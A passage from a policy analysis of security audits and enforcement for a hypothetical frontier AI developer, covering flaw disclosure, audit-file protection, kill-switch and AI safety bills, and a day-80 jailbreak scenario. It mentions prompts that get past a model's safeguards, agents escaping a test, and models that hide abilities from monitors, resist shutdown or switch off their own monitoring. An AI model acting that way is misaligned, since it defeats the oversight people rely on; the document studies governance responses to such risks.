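| An NSA employee on the review team finds an unknown flaw in a supplier's program | Probably, until the supplier learns of it |
| A private tester finds the flaw and tells the supplier at once | Probably not |
| Developer D has left a server open by mistake | No |
| During the NSA's test, the model finds an unknown flaw in a popular web browser | Probably, because the government now knows of it |
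| Developer D's own staff find a flaw with the model and tell only the maker | No |
| A prompt gets past the model's safeguards | Unclear; the charter is older than these safeguards |

Keeping a flaw secret can be justified when the flaw gives access to a hostile government's network. The argument is very weak for a flaw in Developer D's own systems, since secrecy would leave the weights exposed to the same foreign spies the NSA is trying to stop. The review agreement should require every tester, including NSA staff, to report such flaws to the company within a day. If the NSA won't agree, its staff can test the model but stay out of the company's network.

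Flaws that the model finds in other companies' products are harder to handle, because Developer D may never hear about them if the NSA runs the test alone. Developer D should ask for a record of what its model found, or at least a promise that CISA will get one.

The encryption weaknesses that surfaced in December are a recent example. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found them, and the companies told the government, according to WSOC-TV's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. The NSA then urged operators of sensitive networks to upgrade immediately, but Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* notes that the nature of the weaknesses remained unclear. The government deserves credit for warning people, but outsiders can't know whether it is withholding anything for its own use.

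A developer can also report a flaw to Gold Eagle, which the White House set up under the June order as a clearing house for flaws discovered by AI. Gold Eagle passes the reports to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, so a company that reports a flaw there is also telling the NSA's parent department. It would be prudent to tell the software's maker directly at the same time.

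The NSA may have a further interest in the models it reviews. The Next Web repeats a TechTimes report that about six Anthropic engineers are working inside the agency to adapt a model for its operations, possibly including attacks on foreign networks. The claim is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but if it is true, the NSA also uses a model it may have to review.

### Protecting the audit files

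By week 13, the review team's files will show where every copy of the weights is and which attacks came closest to reaching them. A spy who stole the files could skip months of work. Even the NSA has lost material like this. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked some of its top-secret attack tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reports that attackers later used leaked government tools against victims in the United States and abroad.

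The simplest protection is to make fewer copies. If all 32 members of the team kept the full report on a laptop, and each laptop had a 1% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one would be about 27%. The team should instead:

- keep the full report on one offline system, and give each specialist only their own part
- leave raw evidence such as access logs at Developer D, in storage that its staff and agents can't alter, and take away only fingerprints of the files to prove later that nobody has changed them
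- store the map of the weights separately from the list of unfixed weaknesses
- keep the files away from any AI agent that can reach the internet
- ask testers from outside the team to try to steal a dummy copy of the report

Leaving the evidence at the company also avoids a legal problem. US agencies generally can't delete official records at will, so anything the government takes away may remain a target for years. Journalists and competitors can request those records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets, but Developer D should still mark them clearly so that a clerk doesn't release one by mistake.

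### A redacted summary or a published grade

Officials could publish a single grade for Developer D, such as SL2 on RAND's scale. Customers could then easily compare it with other companies, and a low grade would embarrass its managers. But criminals could use a low grade to choose which company to attack. The grade also wouldn't show how thorough the audit was, and the company would have a strong incentive to bargain over it.

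Redacted summaries are harder to compare, but readers are much less likely to misread them. For Developer D, the summary might say that eight testers attacked the company for six weeks without reaching the weights, but couldn't test the cloud supplier's systems at two of the three data centres. It could give the number of findings at each grade, with three still open and none overdue. It would also say that the team withheld one passage for security and another to protect a trade secret, and that the company disputes one grade.

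Officials should publish the summary before the release, while customers are still deciding whether to buy the model. They can add details of each weakness once the retest confirms the repair. If a weakness is still open after 192 days, they should at least publish its grade, its age and the company's explanation. Otherwise, Developer D could keep the weakness secret by never fixing it.

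## Enforcing fixes and stopping a release

If Developer D fixes every finding on time, officials need only check the repairs. If it refuses, they could publicise the problem, cut the company's government contracts, order a repair, impose a fine, delay the release or shut the model down, if the law allows it. Officials should normally try milder measures first because they are easier to justify and reverse, but there may not be time for this ten days before a release.

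### Measures that don't stop a release

The table's contract row follows federal purchasing rules. The repair deadlines come from a model scheme for AI security by Mitch and colleagues at RAND.

| Measure | Who decides | Proof needed | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The agency leading the review | A finding with evidence | Days | The company can correct errors before publication |
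| Loss of federal contracts | The agency that buys the product | "Adequate evidence" for a temporary suspension; more likely than not for a longer ban | A suspension can start at once | A written reply to the agency, then a lawsuit |
| Repair order | A regulator; none has this power over US frontier models yet | A documented breach of a standard | 30 days for critical failures, 90 for moderate ones | Congress would have to create one |
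| Fine | A regulator, usually after a hearing | A violation of a law or an order | Often months | A lawsuit |

Publicity is cheap and needs no new law. The US health department runs a website, often called the "wall of shame", that lists breaches of more than 500 people's health records. Mitch and colleagues think this pressure works best where trust is essential and customers can leave or sue. Developer D's customers may stay, though, if no rival's model is as good.

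Cutting government contracts hurts only a company that needs them. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, but the company was still offering new models in June. If Developer D sells mainly to businesses and consumers, threatening to cut its government contracts probably won't make it postpone a release.

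A repair order lists what the company must fix and by when. In RAND's model, the company would also report its progress at monthly meetings and would pay no penalty if it finished the work. This process suits a badly designed network that takes months to rebuild, but it is far too slow for a flaw that testers find in the last fortnight. An order to Developer D should therefore use the deadlines in its review agreement, which start at 12 hours.

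Fines have to be large to influence a company this size. In its model, RAND suggests fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for a late incident report, and at least $10 million for a systemic security failure, plus perhaps $5 million for each day it continues. RAND would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. If Developer D earns $6 billion a year, its cap is $120 million, or about a week's revenue. At these rates, a systemic failure would reach the cap after 22 days. Developer D could then leave the problem unfixed at no extra cost, unless the regulator also suspended its operations, as RAND's model allows.

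Lawsuits may also delay fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a man accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury trial before the Securities and Exchange Commission could fine him. Developer D could claim the same right, although it is unclear whether the Court's reasoning extends to AI safety rules.

### Four schemes for stopping a model

The American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA access to certain models, and to information about their training and safety tests, before release. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said in June that the president's voluntary order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

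Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) for emergencies. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow or stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The details below come from his text of 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill.

Anthropic has written an AI safety bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Under the bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

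The EU AI Act is the only one of the four already in force. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to do so.

| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
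| Who decides | The NSA, under rules written by Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. | The European Commission |
| What officials must show | Press accounts give no standard; the NSA looks for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help make weapons | That a "covered incident" has happened outside testing | An imminent, foreseeable danger of either over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; for measures to reduce a risk, also a "serious and substantiated concern" |
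| Speed | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 | No waiting period; the company acts "as soon as practicable" | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; the summaries give no deadline for the judge | No fixed deadline; a dialogue may come first |
| Appeal | Press accounts mention none | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Presumably to a higher court | To the EU's courts |
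| Penalties | Press accounts mention none | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules | The summaries mention none | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced on 10 November; before two House committees | Introduced on 23 July; before a House committee in late November | Still a private draft in early November | In force; enforceable since 2 August |

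The two House bills treat government delay in opposite ways. Under the American AI Security Act, Developer D could release its model if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports. This gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time, but a dangerous model could go on sale because the agency was short of staff. Under the Kill Switch Act, an appeal to the Secretary fails automatically if she doesn't answer within five days, and the order stays in force while the appeal is pending.

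#### What counts as an incident

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". Any of these would count:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down
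- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from its monitors
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The last two require no injury or damage, so the Secretary could act fairly early. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still carrying out the test. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

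#### How high Anthropic's threshold is

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed by leading labs had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, because the draft's standard is based on future risk. But it would have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent, and a test on a mock network is indirect evidence of that.

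The draft would put Anthropic, which wrote it, under lighter control than some rival proposals would. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

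#### Whether any of the US schemes will become law

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January. If it does, Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown capability, so the deadline would fall in April, after Developer D's release. The bill sets no such delay for the emergency power, so that power may apply at once.

More likely, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any of these schemes still needs Republican support, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes there and up to 290 in the House.

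#### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already blocked access to a frontier developer's models without any of these bills. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to do this to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

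Export controls are fast, but they exist to keep technology from foreign buyers, and a government can use them against a model without an audit. The law behind them also exempts most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Developer D would have less protection against an export control than against an order under any of the three US proposals.

### Whether auditors should also punish

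Congress could let Developer D's auditors impose penalties, or require them to give their findings to someone else who decides. The four schemes differ widely. Under one, Homeland Security would investigate, issue the order, set the fine and hear the first appeal. The European Commission has similarly broad powers, although the EU's courts can overrule it. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA reviews the model and makes the recommendations that release depends on. Anthropic's draft divides the work among private evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge.

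#### The case for separation

Engineers at Developer D will probably tell auditors more if the auditors can't fine the company for what the engineers disclose. US aviation has long relied on this idea. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty if a pilot promptly reports an honest mistake.

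A separate decision-maker can also catch auditors' errors. Suppose auditors get one serious finding in 20 wrong. If the decision-maker catches four out of five of these mistakes, only one serious finding in 100 leads to an unjust penalty. Auditors who impose the penalty themselves have to notice and admit their own errors, which is harder.

#### The case for combining the roles

The second body needs time to read the evidence, and the company's lawyers can argue their case again. If the decision takes two weeks, a finding on day 80 leads to an order on day 94, after the model has gone on sale.

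Companies may also ignore an inspector who can't punish them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of the industry body that sets reliability and security standards for the US electricity grid. For years it had no legal power to enforce them, and some companies didn't fully comply. It asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005. This is good evidence that someone must be able to impose penalties, but it doesn't show that the auditor should be the one to impose them.

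#### What RAND's case studies show

Mitch and colleagues examined seven US security regimes. The table compares six of the programmes they discuss.

| Programme | Who checks | Who punishes | Evidence in the RAND study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | CISA | CISA | Inspectors helped plants write security plans; legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The same commission | It can suspend a licence and publishes violations |
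| Health records | Health department | The same department | Audits found widespread failures; the number of investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 |
| Cloud services for government | Private assessors | Federal officials | Delays led some agencies to use unapproved services |
| Payment cards | Private assessors and scanning firms | The card industry | Some scanners missed known flaws, so vulnerable companies got certificates |
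| Defence contractors | At first the contractors themselves; now outside assessors for many | Defense Department | Audits in 2019 found missing basic controls |

Both arrangements have failed. The health department had combined powers but too few people to use them, and the payment-card industry had separate assessors whose tools didn't work well enough. Staffing and test quality seem to matter at least as much as who imposes the penalty, but Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which approaches produced the best security.

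The study does weaken the argument about candour, because chemical plants worked closely with inspectors from the same agency that could penalise them. Cooperation was probably easier because regulators in most of the programmes reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations and gave everyone else a chance to fix the problem first.

#### When the chemical programme lost its authority

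More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites that the chemical programme protected. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and Mitch and colleagues note that CISA can no longer enforce its rules. Inspections stopped too, because the same law had authorised them, and CISA could only advise plants that wanted help.

Separating the auditor from the enforcer would not have saved the programme if both had relied on the expired law. Congress could avoid this problem by giving an AI law no expiry date. If it insists on one, it should put the auditors' right of access in a separate, permanent law, so that officials could still find out what was wrong even if their enforcement powers lapsed.

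#### A workable division

Under RAND's compulsory model scheme, a single Commerce Department body can both inspect and fine developers, with a five-member board overseeing major penalties. In RAND's two voluntary schemes, someone other than the auditor decides how to act on the findings.

For a company like Developer D, the best arrangement is to have different people audit and enforce, but within the same department. The auditors would grade each finding and send it to an enforcement officer, who would have 48 hours to decide what to do. If a finding had the highest grade, N5, the lead auditor could pause the model's release for three days so that the company couldn't release it before the officer decided. The officer would see the evidence for each finding but not the notes of confidential interviews. Congress would have to create these powers.

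### One finding, ten days before release

On day 80, after nine hours of searching, the testers find a set of prompts that gets past the final model's safeguards in 18 of 20 attempts. In earlier tests without safeguards, the model took over a defended mock network in 2 of 40 runs.

A customer who knew the prompts would therefore have about a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05) of taking over a similar network on each try. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be about 90%. Developer D says a proper fix will take three weeks. It wants to release the model on day 90 anyway and block the known prompts in the meantime.

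Suppose that all three US proposals were law. The four schemes would lead to quite different results.

| Scheme | Could it stop the release on day 90? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes, if the NSA's review is still open | Developer D, by carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Almost certainly not | Nobody, until an incident happens |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if a judge agrees in time | Commerce, by proving an imminent catastrophe |
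| EU AI Act | Probably not, though the Commission could restrict the model in Europe later | The Commission, by justifying its request |

Under the American AI Security Act, the result depends on when the NSA received the model. If Developer D handed it over on day 1, the review would have ended by day 60, 20 days before the testers found the prompts. If Developer D handed over the finished version on day 77, the NSA would have until day 107, or day 137 with the extension. The NSA could then recommend a fix, which Developer D would generally have to make before the release. The bill requires another review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model, but it may be unclear whether that covers changes to a model still under review. Congress should therefore start the review period only when the developer submits the version it intends to sell.

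The Kill Switch Act wouldn't help, because the testers found the prompts during structured testing and no incident has occurred. The bill also covers only companies whose technology earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The new model hasn't earned anything yet, though Developer D might qualify through its older models. If a customer later used the prompts to cause $100 million in damage, Homeland Security could probably order a shutdown, but only after the damage had occurred.

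The bill would work much better if the finding were that one of Developer D's internal agents had switched off its own monitoring during ordinary work. If the company and the agent's model were covered, the Secretary could order the agent's shutdown that day, even if it had done no damage. However, a judge applying Anthropic's test might not find that a catastrophe was imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator who considered the risk imminent would have to tell the Commerce Department by day 83, leaving the government a week to persuade the judge. Its best argument would be that one cyberattack can spread to thousands of companies, as NotPetya did in 2017, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. Developer D would answer that a 5% success rate on a mock network falls far short of showing such a risk. Few judges could weigh the evidence confidently in a week, and if the judge needed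 longer, the release would go ahead unless the court temporarily halted it.

In the EU, the Commission could start a dialogue with Developer D and accept a binding promise, such as releasing the model in Europe without its hacking abilities until the fix was ready. Without a promise, the Commission would probably need its own evaluation, which would take more than ten days, before it could require measures against the risk. It is also disputed whether the act applies before a release. If Developer D later refused a request to withdraw the model, the fine could reach 3% of its turnover, or $180 million. Under the Kill Switch Act, Developer D would owe the same amount after defying an order for nine days.

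None of the US proposals is law, so officials should set the terms for delaying a release in the review agreement, before anyone knows the results. Developer D could promise to postpone its release for up to 30 days after an N5 finding that it can't mitigate, and to let a named outside expert decide any dispute about the grade. If the company broke its promise, a court might award damages instead of blocking the release. But its managers would have to explain publicly why they had abandoned a rule they had recently accepted.

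### Objections to enforcement

Critics worry that strict rules slow innovation. Mitch and colleagues report that many small businesses find federal security requirements a serious barrier to defence work. They also warn that strict AI rules could help large companies and foreign competitors. The Kill Switch Act would exempt most small developers, since it covers only systems that needed more than $100 million of computing. Gottheimer says his bill is meant to "safely deploy AI, and win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

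Delay is still expensive for the companies that these laws do cover. If Developer D's new model would earn $5 million a day, a 60-day delay would postpone $300 million in sales. Officials could hardly justify that to prevent a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack, an expected loss of $10 million, but they could easily justify it to prevent a 10% chance of a $10 billion attack, an expected loss of $1 billion. Such estimates are rough, but they are a good reason to reserve delays for the worst findings and to end them as soon as the company has fixed the problem.

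Political misuse of the power to stop a release is a more serious concern. Within five months, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models. Whatever the reasons, a developer that has quarrelled with the White House will wonder whether the government will treat its next safety finding fairly. Anthropic's draft bill would allow only a judge to halt a model and forbid every other federal agency to do so on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

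Review by a judge is the best protection against a political decision, but requiring it in advance delays emergency orders. Congress could let officials pause a release for seven days on their own and require a judge's approval for a longer pause. Congress should add a similar limit to the Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no end date. The judge could see classified evidence in private, and the government could publish the reasons for each order without the dangerous details.

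Enforcement may also lead developers to hide problems. If every recorded weakness can lead to a fine, Developer D's managers may tell staff not to write weaknesses down, or to stop looking for them. But problems also stay hidden when nobody enforces the rules. The health department relied on companies' self-assessments for years, and discovered how many companies lacked basic safeguards only when it began its own audits.

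Penalties can be set so that reporting a flaw costs a company less than hiding it. Suppose a repair would cost Developer D $5 million, and hiding the flaw carries a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty. Hiding it has an expected cost of $10 million, so reporting it is cheaper. If officials also fined the company $10 million for a flaw it had reported, reporting would cost $15 million, and hiding the flaw would be cheaper. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but doesn't guarantee a reduction. Developer D would have a stronger reason to report its flaws if the law ruled out fines for any flaw that a company reported promptly and fixed on time, and kept the heaviest penalties for concealment.
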